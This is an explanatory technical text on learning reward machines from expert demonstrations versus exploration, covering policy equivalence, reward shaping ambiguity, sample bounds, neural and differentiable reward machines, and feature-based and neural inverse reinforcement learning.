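Most IRL methods assume a Markovian reward, but demonstrations also contain evidence about rewards that depend on the past. An expert fetching coffee leaves the same cell in one direction before getting the coffee and in another afterwards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses such differences to work out the states and transitions of the expert's reward machine. A reward machine can therefore be learned from demonstrations as well as from exploration. Without the rewards, though, the learner can't fully determine the numbers the machine outputs, and sometimes it can't tell success from failure.

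### Inferring machine states from behaviour

The expert knows the current machine state u and follows a policy π(a | s, u). The learner sees the environment states, their labels and the expert's actions, but neither u nor the rewards. Shehab and colleagues therefore describe the expert's behaviour by a "prefix tree policy". For each attainable label sequence σ, and each environment state s where the expert can be after σ, it gives the probabilities of the expert's next action:

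π(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, u), where u is the machine state after reading σ

If two label sequences lead to the same machine state, the expert acts with the same probabilities in any given cell after either sequence. So if the probabilities differ in even one cell, the sequences must lead to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example.

In the Coffee task, an expert who starts in (4,6) has produced only the label {}. After fetching coffee and returning to the same cell, the expert has produced the sequence {}, {coffee}, {}. The expert mostly goes left the first time and down the second time, so these two sequences form a negative example.

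An expert can act the same way in two different machine states, so we can't conclude from identical behaviour that two sequences lead to the same state.

### From pairs of sequences to a machine

The learner passes the negative examples to a SAT solver and, like JIRP, looks for the smallest machine that works. The formula encodes the transitions much as JIRP's does, but two new rules take the place of the ones about rewards:

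- The two sequences of a negative example, read from the initial state, end in different states.
- Optionally, if a label takes the machine into a state, the same label keeps it there.

The optional rule, called "non-stuttering", suits tasks where the time the agent spends on each stage doesn't matter. It also lets the learner collapse repeated labels, which leaves fewer pairs to encode.

One state is not enough, so suppose there are two, v₀ and v₁. With this rule, the single pair from (4,6) determines how the machine responds to {} and {coffee}. Both sequences end in {}, so if {} led to the same state from v₀ and v₁, both would end in that state and the machine could not explain the difference in behaviour. The non-stuttering rule also prevents {} from swapping the two states. So {} must leave the state unchanged, and only {coffee} can explain the change in behaviour. It takes the machine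 from v₀ to v₁ and then keeps it there. An agent learning from rewards had to walk into a wall to rule out a machine that counts empty labels, but here the rule excludes that machine from the start.

The solver returns a machine without rewards. To find the rewards, the learner builds the product of this machine and the environment and applies an ordinary IRL method to it, with the reward restricted to depend only on the machine state and the label.

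### What this requires of the expert

The search for states and transitions needs only an expert whose action probabilities depend solely on the environment state and the machine state. It doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, and the expert doesn't have to be competent. An expert who deliberately avoided every reward would reveal the same machine states as one who pursued rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour can't separate goals from biases therefore applies to the reward values, but much less to the machine's structure.

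Finding the reward values requires stronger assumptions. Shehab and colleagues use the maximum causal entropy model of the expert, in which λ weights the bonus for acting randomly. The learner must know λ, the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ. As with β in the Boltzmann model, a wrong λ rescales all the inferred rewards.

This model of the expert also affects what data the learner gets. A maximum-entropy expert has some chance of taking any action, so with enough demonstrations the learner will see every attainable label sequence. If the expert were strictly optimal, it would never visit the office without coffee, and the learner would never see what it does after such a visit.

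Even the weaker requirement for the structure can fail. If a person takes a slower but easier route after the third delivery because they are tired, the learner needs another machine state to explain the change, although the reward is the same. An expert may also need to remember things that are out of sight. In the cookie domain, an expert who has found the green room empty heads for the blue one. A learner that sees only the rooms would use separate machine states for the hallway before and after that discovery, even though a one-state machine predicts every reward. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* distinguishes memory for hidden information from memory for progress on a task and aims to recover only the latter, but the two can look the same in behaviour alone.

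### The coffee task from both kinds of data

An exploring agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of the trace {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, and only zeros when it goes straight to the office. From such traces, JIRP eventually learns the two-state coffee machine, which specifies both the sequence of events that earns a reward and the value of that reward, 1.

An observer watching an expert records the same labels, but with the expert's moves instead of the rewards. As shown above, the change of direction at (4,6) is enough to find the two states and the role of {coffee}. The expert sometimes wanders into the office without coffee and still heads for the coffee machine afterwards, so the observer can also tell that {office} doesn't take the reward machine from v₀ to v₁. The episode ends on delivery, so there is no later behaviour to explain.

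The observer then has to find reward values that explain the behaviour, and many different values do. Here are two sets that fit perfectly when γ is 0.9:

| Step | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| any step without coffee that doesn't fetch it | 0 | 0 |
| getting the coffee | 0 | 0.9 |
| any other step with coffee in hand | 0 | −0.1 |
| reaching the office with coffee | 1 | 0 |

The four-step walk from (4,6) yields rewards of 0, 0, 0, 1 under the true rewards and 0.9, −0.1, −0.1, 0 under the alternative. Both sequences have a discounted return of 0.729. Under the alternative, the expert gets a positive reward for picking up the coffee, penalties while carrying it, and nothing for delivering it, so the expert goes to the office to end the penalties.

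The alternative is the true reward plus the shaping rewards from the earlier coffee example. Any other choice of Φ would also leave the expert's behaviour unchanged, so the observer can freely choose one number for each machine state. Requiring the reward to depend only on the machine state and the label doesn't remove this freedom, because the shaping depends only on the current state u and the next state u′, and u and the label determine u′.

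This ambiguity is harmless if someone moves the coffee machine, because shaping on machine states preserves the optimal policy in every building. But it matters if γ changes. With γ = 0.99, an agent using the alternative rewards would not pick up the coffee if the office is 11 or more steps from the coffee machine, because the penalties would add up to more than 0.9. The true rewards would still make the delivery worthwhile. The alternative machine would also mislead a person reading it to learn what the expert wants.

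*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) infers a reward machine from optimal demonstrations of delivering both coffee and mail in the office gridworld. The true machine gives a reward only for the final delivery, but the inferred one gave a reward of 0.80 for picking up coffee. It also had six states instead of four. One of the extra transitions was for passing the marked place D, which was simply on the expert's way to the coffee.

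The extra transition appears because Saqur and colleagues found the structure with Toro Icarte and colleagues' search, which looks for machines that help predict the next label. Passing D helps predict that an expert will soon reach the coffee. Comparing actions in the same cell should avoid this mistake, because an expert acts the same way there whether or not they have passed D. The six-state machine was still good enough to act on. Agents trained with machines learned this way solved four office tasks on which two standard IRL methods without memory failed.

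### Machines that produce the same behaviour

Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines policy-equivalent in a given environment if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy. An observer can at best identify a reward machine up to policy equivalence, because policy-equivalent machines lead to identical demonstrations.

Two machines that give equal rewards on every attainable label sequence are policy-equivalent, because every policy earns the same return under both and so the same policy is best under both. JIRP converges to a machine with the right rewards on every attainable sequence, so that machine is policy-equivalent to the true one. However, policy-equivalent machines can give different rewards. The two sets of coffee rewards differ at almost every step with coffee but produce the same behaviour.

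Policy-equivalent machines can also differ in their number of states. In Shehab and colleagues' "stack-avoid" task, a robot has to stack three coloured blocks in one arrangement and then in another, without passing through a forbidden arrangement. The true machine has four states. If the robot succeeds, the machine moves to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever. If the robot makes the forbidden arrangement, it gets a reward of 0.2 once, and the machine moves to a state that gives a reward of 0 for ever.

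In both these final states, the robot's actions cannot change its rewards, so a maximum-entropy expert acts completely at random and no negative example can separate the two states. The learner found a three-state machine that merges success and failure and still explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of about 100, so a three-state machine can make up for the missing state by giving a reward of about 100 at the moment of success, 0.2 for the forbidden arrangement, and nothing afterwards.

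An exploring agent would see the difference at once, because it would keep receiving a reward of 1 in one case and 0 in the other. The observer has to rely on the rewards inferred for entering the merged state. If those are wrong, the machine's structure doesn't show that one outcome is a failure.

### How long must the sequences be?

The prefix tree policy covers sequences of unlimited length, but the learner can only use a finite part of it. Shehab and colleagues proved that sequences of up to

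|S| · u_max²

labels are enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper limit on the number of machine states. If the learner knows the expert's policy after all attainable sequences of this length, it recovers a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

The proof works by running the true and learned machines side by side and cutting out loops. The same argument shows how soon an exploring agent can reach an error. For the office with two machine states, the limit is again 432 steps.

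Much shorter sequences were enough in the experiments. In "patrol", the agent had to visit four rooms in a fixed order in a 4-by-4 grid. A second version had nine cells, including a hallway between the rooms. In "stack", the robot had to put the blocks into three arrangements in order. The limits in the table use the number of states in the true machine.

| Task | Theoretical limit | Length used | Negative examples | Result |
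|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | the true structure |
| Patrol with hallway | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | the true structure |
| Stack | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | the true structure |
| Stack-avoid | 960 | 8 | 24,763 | a smaller machine that fits |

The SAT solver took less than three seconds for each of these. Without the non-stuttering rule, the patrol task had 168,341 negative examples instead of 7,264, and solving took seven seconds instead of 0.8. The hallway required longer sequences because the agent must cross it between rooms, so reaching the later machine states takes more labels.

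These four tests show that the method works when the learner knows the expert's exact action probabilities, but a real observer has only a limited number of demonstrations.

### Learning from a limited number of demonstrations

With limited data, the learner estimates each probability by counting how often the expert took each action in a cell after a given sequence. Two estimates almost always differ slightly by chance, so treating every difference as a negative example would give the solver false information.

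Shehab and colleagues accept a pair only if the difference is large compared with the likely error. Let d be the sum of the differences between the two sets of estimated action probabilities. With |A| actions and n visits, the chance that an estimate is off by more than d/2 is at most

(2^|A| − 2) · e^(−nd²/8)

They add this figure for both sequences and accept the pair if the total is at most α, a threshold that the user chooses.

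Suppose an expert in (4,6) goes left 70% of the time before getting coffee and down 70% of the time afterwards, and takes each of the other actions 10% of the time. The differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to 1.2. With α = 0.05, the learner needs 36 visits after each sequence to accept the pair. If the differences were a tenth as large, it would need about 3,500, so learning the machine from an expert with weak preferences is very slow.

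Some false pairs remain, and a single one can make the SAT formula unsolvable. Shehab and colleagues therefore use a "weighted MAX-SAT" solver, which must satisfy the basic rules for a machine and then satisfies as many of the negative examples as possible. Without this tolerance, chance differences in behaviour could add states to the machine, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* describes for noisy rewards.

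More demonstrations narrow down the candidates, but not steadily. In the stack task, with demonstrations of 20 steps, 24 solutions fitted 1,000 demonstrations and four fitted 5,000. Only two fitted a million, both of them the true machine with its states numbered differently. In stack-avoid, four solutions fitted 1,000 demonstrations, and the same four still fitted a million. The expert acts at random after the forbidden arrangement, so the sequences that would rule out more of them rarely occur.

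### A robot arm and thirsty mice

Shehab and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated two-joint robot arm, which had to reach a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. They divided the arm's continuous positions and speeds into 17.4 million discrete states and collected a million demonstrations of 160 steps each. Depending on α, between 1.4% and 1.9% of the negative examples were false. The ordinary SAT formula had no solution, but the MAX-SAT version found two possible structures, the same two that remained when the researchers used the true machine to identify and remove the false examples.

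The arm's expert was a neural network that moved towards the current target, and the researchers switched the target each time the arm reached one. Because this expert was not a maximum-entropy optimum for any reward machine, the result is good evidence that the structure can be recovered from a different kind of expert. The test didn't recover reward values, so it provides no evidence about them.

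The mouse data provide a test without a known answer. Ten thirsty mice moved through a dark maze with 127 places, and the learner received 200 recorded paths of 22 steps. The labels distinguished the water, the home area and everywhere else. With a limit of two machine states, only one structure fitted, in which the mice first head for the water and then explore or go home after drinking. This agrees with earlier studies of the same mice.

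The reward values fit much less well. In the data, the mice never visited most places, so about 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero. The researchers raised these to 0.05 because the IRL step needs their logarithms. The policy implied by the inferred rewards differed from the estimated policy by 2.66 on their measure, compared with 2.97 for a policy that acts at random. Adding a third machine state made the fit slightly worse, at 2.71. The two states plausibly describe how thirst changes a mouse's behaviour, but the inferred rewards explain little of what the mice did.

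### Learning the events as well

In all these tests, the learner received labels marking which places counted as water, a target or a room. In April 2026, the same three researchers removed the need for these labels in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. The learner receives only the sequence of environment states and the expert's action probabilities, and has to infer which states share a label.

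If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two different paths, we can still infer that the paths lead to different machine states. The SAT formula has additional variables that assign each environment state one label. The solver must then find labels and transitions that together lead every such pair of paths to different machine states. In the office, it would give (3,6) a different label from ordinary cells because passing through it changes what the expert does later, but it couldn't determine that the label means "coffee".

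Paths of up to |S| · u_max² steps are again enough, but there are far more paths than label sequences, because many paths have the same labels. In a version of the patrol task with 16 cells, paths of up to nine steps produced about 414 million negative examples, taking up nearly 25 gigabytes. Using a random sample of these examples, the learner still recovered the correct machine and correctly sorted the cells into rooms.

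The learner can reduce the amount of data it needs by choosing which paths to ask about. It first uses short paths to find a set of candidate machines. Then it looks for pairs of longer paths that end in the same cell, where about half the candidates predict the same machine state for both paths and the rest predict different states. It asks how the expert would act after each path. If the expert would act differently, the learner can discard every candidate that predicted the same state. This resembles L*, except that the answers describe behaviour instead of rewards.

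In the patrol task, the learner started with 1,152 candidates. When it used a sample of 200 to choose its questions, it reached the correct answer in 96.6% of 30 trials by the time the paths were 13 steps long. With randomly chosen questions, an average of 378 candidates remained. Choosing questions with the sample reduced the memory needed for negative examples to about 0.15 gigabytes and halved the total running time.

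In another task, a warehouse robot had to pick up and drop off goods repeatedly while avoiding a danger zone. The learner again found the correct machine and labels. With a sample of 100 candidates, all 15 trials succeeded by a path length of 12, while asking random questions had made no useful progress at a length of 20.

The paper describes itself as a foundation, not a complete practical method. It assumes exact knowledge of the expert's action probabilities and a small, discrete environment. The learner must also be able to find out how the expert would act after any path, which is easy with a simulated expert and much harder with a person or a mouse. The paper relies on the 2025 method for the reward values, so the assumptions about a maximum-entropy expert and known transition probabilities still apply.

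### Combining an expert with other information

Several methods give the learner part of the information that demonstrations leave out. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) combines L* with IRL. L* generates a sequence of subgoals, a demonstrator tries to carry it out, and the environment signals whether the task is complete. If it is, the demonstrator records several demonstrations of the same sequence. Once L* has produced a hypothesis machine, a neural network learns rewards that depend on both the environment state and the machine state. If the resulting policy succeeds too rarely, the learner looks for a sequence that the machine classifies wrongly and returns it to L* as a counterexample.

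In a simulated flying task, the agent had to visit regions 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 0 again, and any other order meant failure. On ten new maps, policies that used the reward machine succeeded 96% of the time. IRL with a flag for each visited region succeeded 11% of the time, because a flag can't record a second visit, and IRL without memory almost never succeeded. On a simpler task, IRL with flags succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 95% for the reward machine.

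The comparison shows that the memory matters, but Memarian and colleagues don't infer the task from behaviour alone. The yes-or-no signal from the environment already defines success, so an exploring agent could have used it as a reward. The demonstrator contributes sequences that the agent would struggle to produce by itself.

A person can also design the reward machine but leave its reward values blank for the learner to fill in. Zhou and Li (2022) do this in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, for tasks with keys, locked doors and hidden objects. The learner chooses values that make the expert's demonstrations score higher than the agent's own attempts. These values are difficult to choose by hand because an agent may repeat a stage that earns too much reward instead of finishing the task. In one of their tasks, agents with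 an ordinary handwritten reward machine achieved nothing in five million steps.

With the inferred reward values, a single demonstration was enough for good performance in all three tasks, but in two of them the learner also needed a person to constrain the values. Stating which rewards couldn't be positive and which couldn't be negative was enough. Zhou and Li need very few demonstrations because a person supplies the structure and some information about the values. The reward machines learned in small environments also sped up training in larger ones.

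Robotics researchers have also tried to learn the structure of reward machines from demonstrations. According to Shehab and colleagues, a 2021 method by Camacho and colleagues for vision-based manipulation learns from observed events alone, but handles only single-stage tasks. Its reward machine mainly gives the robot more frequent rewards on the way to the goal. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) presents a method that learns machines for longer tasks from visual demonstrations. The method identifies the important events together with the machine, so a person doesn't have to list them. A robot agent then learned an optimal policy using the inferred machine.

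### What exploration cannot supply

An exploring agent avoids most of the difficulties of learning from experts, but only because someone has already built the reward into the environment. In the office, a program has to detect that the agent has delivered the coffee and give it a reward of 1. If nobody has written that program, the agent receives only zeros, however well it explores. The agent can therefore discover the structure of a goal only if someone has already turned that goal into a reward signal.

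Demonstrations can reveal such a goal. Nobody wrote a reward function for the thirsty mice, but their paths alone showed that reaching the water changes what they do next.

| | Exploration (JIRP) | Demonstrations (Shehab and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | labels and the reward at every step | environment states, labels and the expert's actions |
| Role of the expert | none | provides all the evidence; must be a maximum-entropy optimum for the reward values |
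| Knowledge of the dynamics | not needed | needed for the reward values, but not for the structure |
| Labels | needed | needed in the 2025 method, inferred in the 2026 one |
| What the learner recovers | a machine with the right rewards on every attainable label sequence | a policy-equivalent machine, whose reward values may differ from the true ones |
| Typical failure | never finds the first reward, or leaves out a step that it never tried to skip | merges states in which the expert acts alike, or adds states for the expert's habits |

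## Where does function approximation enter each method?

When an agent learns a reward machine by exploring, a neural network usually replaces the Q-table, while the machine stays an exact finite-state machine. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward itself is unknown, so a weighted sum of features or a neural network approximates the reward function, and a separate network often represents the policy.

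### Networks for the Q-values

A Q-table needs one entry for each pair of state and action. In WaterWorld, the positions and speeds of the balls are real numbers, so the agent almost never sees the same state twice. A neural network can estimate the value of a new state from similar states in its training data.

The standard method is DQN ("deep Q-network"). It stores the agent's steps in a replay buffer, draws random batches from it, and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error

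(r + γ max q_θ′(s′, a′) − q_θ(s, a))²

Here θ′ is an older copy of the weights, which DQN refreshes only occasionally so that the target doesn't move with every update. Because the maximum favours estimates that are too high by chance, a variant called double DQN picks the next action with the current network and takes that action's value from the older copy. If the current network rates two actions at 0.5 and 0.6, and the older copy rates them at 0.8 and 0.4, DQN uses the older copy's maximum, 0.8, while double DQN picks the second action and uses 0.4.

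Deep QRM trains one network per machine state. After a step with label ℓ, the network for u is trained toward the target δᵣ(u, ℓ) + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), where the network for the next machine state u′ supplies the q-values. CRM instead trains a single network that takes the machine state as an extra input. The two methods differ with networks but not with tables. Updating one of QRM's networks doesn't change the others, but each has to learn the layout of the environment separately.

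Toro Icarte and colleagues compared deep QRM with CRM in WaterWorld and found similar performance. Deep QRM used networks with six layers of 64 units, while CRM needed one network with three layers of 1,024. Each QRM network had about 20,000 weights between these layers, and the CRM network had about 2.1 million. However, CRM is much easier to combine with other algorithms. For a simulated running robot with continuous actions, they combined CRM with DDPG, which trains a second network to choose the actions, but they did not see how to do the same with QRM.

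The robot experiments show when imagined experience helps a network. In one task, the robot had to run back and forth between two points. A robot that reaches one point while heading for the other produces a useful imagined reward. With CRM, the robot averaged nine laps per episode by the end of training, while DDPG alone was no better than random after 30 million steps, which took over three days. In another task, the robot had to pass a series of points and earned a reward only at the last one, so imagined steps could add little. CRM was unreliable there, and a hierarchical method that trained a sub-policy for each stage did best.

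### Which guarantees lapse

The convergence guarantee of QRM and CRM holds only for tables. In a network, changing a weight to correct one value also changes others.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a single weight w gives two states the values w and 2w, and all rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. A step from the first state to the second has the target 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, so the update adds 0.1 × (1.8w − w) = 0.08w to the weight. If the agent trains only on this step, w grows tenfold in about 30 updates. If it also trains equally often on a step from the second state to the end of the episode, w shrinks towards 0, because each of those updates multiplies it by 0.6. The weights can therefore diverge when the agent trains on a different mix of steps from the one the policy would produce, as it does with QRM's imagined experience. In practice,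 the older copy of the weights and the random batches usually keep training stable enough, as the robot results suggest.

When a network replaces the Q-table, only part of JIRP's convergence theorem still holds in a finite environment. The agent still eventually infers a machine with the right rewards, because that part of the proof relies on exploration and exact inference, not on good Q-values. The guarantee about the policy no longer holds. In a continuous environment, the theorem's minimum episode length is also undefined, because it depends on the number of environment states.

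### When the machine is wrong or new

In the three-room gridworlds, deep QRM learned faster than a double DQN that took the machine state as an input, but it was less stable with machines found by tabu search. Toro Icarte and colleagues suspected that these machines were worse and that a bad machine harms deep QRM more, but they did not test this directly.

The explanation is still plausible. Double DQN trains on rewards from the environment, and if the machine state carries no useful information, the network can learn to ignore it. Deep QRM also trains on rewards that the machine assigns to hypothetical steps, and the machine determines which network estimates the value of the next state. One wrong transition in the machine can therefore give several networks wrong training targets.

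Their agent starts a new policy from scratch whenever it adopts a better machine, and they describe transfer from the old policy as an unsolved problem. Transfer should be easier with a separate network for each machine state, because JIRP's rule for copying Q-functions between equivalent states could then copy whole networks. A single network shared by all states has no separate part for each state to copy. Adding a machine state also changes the network's inputs, and training it for the new state changes weights that the old states use. Any machine states stored in the replay buffer belong to the old machine, but the agent can recompute them if it has kept the labels.

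In Prob-IRM, the policy's input includes a probability for each machine state. The 2024 version used tables, so it had to round these probabilities. Rounding to the nearest tenth would give 286 possible sets of probabilities for four machine states and 92,378 for ten, and the tables would need separate entries for each set in every cell. In 2026, Parac and colleagues adopted a network, which can take the probabilities without rounding.

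### Making the machine differentiable

A SAT solver or a logic-learning program finds a reward machine by searching through discrete possibilities. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to real numbers, so it can't adjust a transition that either exists or doesn't. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) replaces each transition with a probability. In this version, exactly one event or "nothing" occurs at each step, and the reward depends on the machine state just entered.

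Let b be a row of probabilities, one for each machine state. Each event e has a matrix T_e, whose entry in row u and column u′ is the probability of moving from u to u′. A neural network looks at the raw observation and outputs a probability P(e) for each event. The update and the predicted reward are

b′ = Σ P(e) · b T_e and r′ = b′R

where the sum runs over the events, and R gives the probability of each possible reward in each machine state.

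Suppose the Coffee task has the machine states "no coffee", "has coffee" and "delivered". The network assigns coffee a probability of 0.8 in one image and the office a probability of 0.9 in a second, with the remaining probability on "nothing" each time. The belief over the machine states moves from (1, 0, 0) to (0.2, 0.8, 0) and then to (0.2, 0.08, 0.72), so the predicted probability of a reward is 0.72. If the agent receives the reward, the loss is −log 0.72 ≈ 0.33. Gradient descent lowers this loss by raising the coffee probability for the first image and the office probability for the second. The network therefore learns from rewards, without anyone labelling the images.

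In these experiments, Umili and colleagues supplied the correct reward machine and trained only the detector. The agents moved around a grid containing items such as a pickaxe and a door, and observed either their own coordinates or a 64-by-64-pixel image. Agents using the trained detector collected more reward than agents with recurrent networks, and nearly as much as agents with the same machine and a perfect detector.

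The method has trouble when rewards are rare. In one task, the agent has to visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order. If only the completed task earns a reward, the detector learns nothing from a failed episode, and from a success it learns only that the last image contained one of the three items. The researchers therefore gave higher rewards for machine states closer to the goal, which helps considerably because the rewards then reveal the agent's progress. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) presents a method for agents with many tasks, and in its experiments this method reduced the problem.

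Even unlimited data may leave the names of the events ambiguous. If the detector swaps "pickaxe" and "door" in this task, every predicted reward stays the same. Umili and colleagues wrote an algorithm that counts the symbol mappings that fit all possible data. Five symbols can be mapped to one another in 3,125 ways. On average, about 27 of these fitted for tasks that only required visits, and six for tasks that also required avoiding certain items. A swap doesn't hurt the agent in the same task, but it would if someone reused the detector in a task where the order of the two events matters.

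### Learning the whole machine by gradient descent

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, use gradient descent to train the transitions and rewards as well as the detector. The user chooses how many machine states and events the model has.

They use a softmax with a temperature τ to push the probabilities towards a definite machine. A softmax turns numbers into probabilities, and dividing the numbers by a small τ first gives the largest one nearly all the probability. If two transitions have parameters 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, but the first has a probability of 0.99995 at τ = 0.1.

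Dewidar and Umili repeated the grid experiments with the correct number of events and 5 or 30 machine states. Their agents generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, especially in tasks with items to avoid. The researchers attribute this to the immediate penalty for touching such an item, which gives the model a clear signal. The number of machine states made little difference.

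These results show that the learned machine is useful as memory, but the researchers report only the rewards earned, not whether the machine matched the true one. The method does not favour a minimal machine, and a 30-state machine with unnamed events could be hard to read. Gradient descent also does not guarantee that the machine fits all the recorded traces, whereas a SAT solver does. However, the method needs neither a labelling function nor a list of event names.

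In *DeepDFA* (2026), Umili and colleagues returned to the version with a known machine. In one test, a network trained on sequences of up to five handwritten digits to classify them by rules about their order. On sequences of 10 and 15 digits, the model given the rules was more accurate than recurrent networks and transformers, which had to learn the rules from examples.

*DeepDFA* also explains why a learned detector fits badly with a replay buffer. The buffer stores the detector's beliefs at the time, which become outdated as the detector improves. CRM's imagined steps have a similar weakness, since a wrong detector produces wrong imagined rewards. The paper therefore recommends algorithms that train only on fresh data and leaves other algorithms to future work.

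### Recurrent networks as memory

A recurrent network keeps a list of real numbers h and updates it at every step by h′ = f(h, o), where o is the new observation. A policy takes h as its input. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is also a state machine, with infinitely many possible states. The network needs no events and no limit on the number of states, but it is hard to interpret.

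Training an agent's recurrent memory may matter less than one would expect. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave the recurrent part fixed random weights and trained only the layers around it. In one of their agents, this left about 332,000 of 1.12 million weights to train. These agents could recall information over hundreds of steps and matched fully trained ones on most tasks, with modest losses on a few. This suggests that a network can store its history easily and that learning which parts of it matter is harder. If so, the recurrent baselines in the reward-machine experiments may have failed because they lacked a good learning signal rather than memory. But Wang and colleagues did not test those tasks, and they cite an earlier study in which agents with untrained recurrent networks failed at counting.

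*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) combines a finite memory with gradient training. At each step, the agent randomly picks both its next memory state and its action, and it learns both choices in the same way. If an episode goes well from some step on, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the memory update and the action it chose there. In the cookie domain, this could reward the agent for remembering that the green room was empty, even though it doesn't need that memory to predict rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues had considered searching for the machine whose best policy receives the most reward, but thought this would take too much computation. Gradient training avoids that computation by improving the memory and the policy together.

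Kar and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks towards zero as training goes on. Training therefore settles on a policy that no small change improves, but that policy need not be optimal. In five test environments, their method did better than two methods that learn a memory by predicting observations.

| Memory | What training adjusts | Does it give the reward for imagined steps? |
|---|---|---|
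| Reward machine from JIRP | a solver finds the states, transitions and rewards | yes |
| Fully learnable neural reward machine | probabilities of events, transitions and rewards | yes, but unreliable early in training |
| Finite memory of Kar and colleagues | memory updates and actions | no |
| Recurrent network | the weights of the memory and the policy | no |
| Random recurrent network of Wang and colleagues | only the layers around the memory | no |

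The last column matters because QRM's speed comes mainly from imagined steps. A recurrent network may record that the agent has no coffee, but it doesn't specify what reward the agent would have received for the same walk with coffee.

### Rewards as weighted sums of features

The first function approximation in IRL was a weighted sum. Ng and Russell's 2000 paper describes each state by hand-chosen features φ₁, φ₂, … and writes the reward as R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of the values it would have if each feature alone were the reward. The problem therefore remains a linear program even with infinitely many states, although the learner can check only a sample of them. There may be no weights that make the expert optimal, so the program allows violations of the optimality constraints but penalises them.

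*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the expert's feature totals, where a feature total is the discounted sum of a feature over an episode. Suppose a robot can reach its charger by a short route over a wet floor or a longer dry one. The features are "at the charger" and "on wet floor", and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Behaviour | Charger total | Wet-floor total |
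|---|---|---|
| short route: wet floor, then charger | 0.9 | 1 |
| long route: two dry cells, then charger | 0.81 | 0 |
| stay put | 0 | 0 |

The expert takes the long route. The learner starts with some policy, say the short route, and proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for weights, with w₁² + w₂² at most 1, that make the expert beat the short route by as much as possible. These are −0.09 for the charger and −0.996 for the wet floor. The best policy for them is to stay put.
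2. It now looks for weights that make the expert beat both the short route and staying put. The best choice is 0.743 for the charger and −0.669 for the wet floor, with a margin of 0.60 over each. The best policy for these weights is the long route.
3. This policy has the same feature totals as the expert, so the learner stops.

The true weights may be different, but if the true reward is any weighted sum of these features, the robot now earns as much as the expert. If all its feature totals are only close to the expert's, its return is close to the expert's too.

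The features have to include everything the expert cares about. If nobody had listed "on wet floor", the learner would have only the expert's charger total, 0.81, to match. A robot that takes the wet route 90% of the time and stays put otherwise has the same total, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it would count as a perfect match. Memarian and colleagues note that, for linear rewards in general, demonstrations can't make up for a missing feature, and that designing features takes a lot of work.

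The method is also slow, because the learner has to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time it changes the weights. Later methods try to avoid this.

### Rewards as neural networks

A network can build its own features from raw observations. Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained one to output a reward for each state, using the noisy expert model of Ziebart and colleagues. The loss is

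log Z − (average reward of the expert's paths)

where Z is again the sum of e^(reward) over all possible paths. Lowering this loss makes the expert's paths more probable. The training signal for each state is simply how often the expert visits it minus how often the current model predicts a visit. If the expert enters a cell 0.9 times per episode and the model predicts 0.4, the reward for that cell should go up. The signal then passes back through the network to its weights. To calculate the predicted visits, the learner still has to solve the inner problem after every update, and it needs the transition probabilities.

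Memarian and colleagues use a reward network of this kind that also takes the machine state as an input. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the expert's actions. The learner computes the Q-values for the current reward network and how they change with each of its weights, then updates the weights to reduce this loss.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, shortened the inner problem so that IRL could work on real robots, where nobody can add up all possible paths. They estimate Z from paths that the current policy produces:

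Z ≈ average of e^(reward of the path) / q(path)

where q(path) is the probability that the policy produces that path. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the policy produces some paths more often than others. The policy takes only a few training steps after each change to the reward, instead of starting again and training to the end. A poor policy makes the estimate unreliable. A path with reward 2 and probability 0.5 contributes e²/0.5 ≈ 15, whereas a path with reward 1 and probability 0.01 contributes about 272, so the result depends on whether the rare path happens to be in the sample. As the policy improves, it produces more of the paths that matter.

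Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Fu, Luo and Levine define the probability that a step came from the expert as

D = e^f / (e^f + π(a | s))

where f is the output of the reward network and π is the agent's policy. The loss is the usual one for classifiers. The agent's reward is f − log π(a | s), which is high for steps that look like the expert's. The classifier and the policy take turns improving, so the learner never has to solve the inner problem completely. Once D is one half everywhere, the classifier can't tell the two apart.

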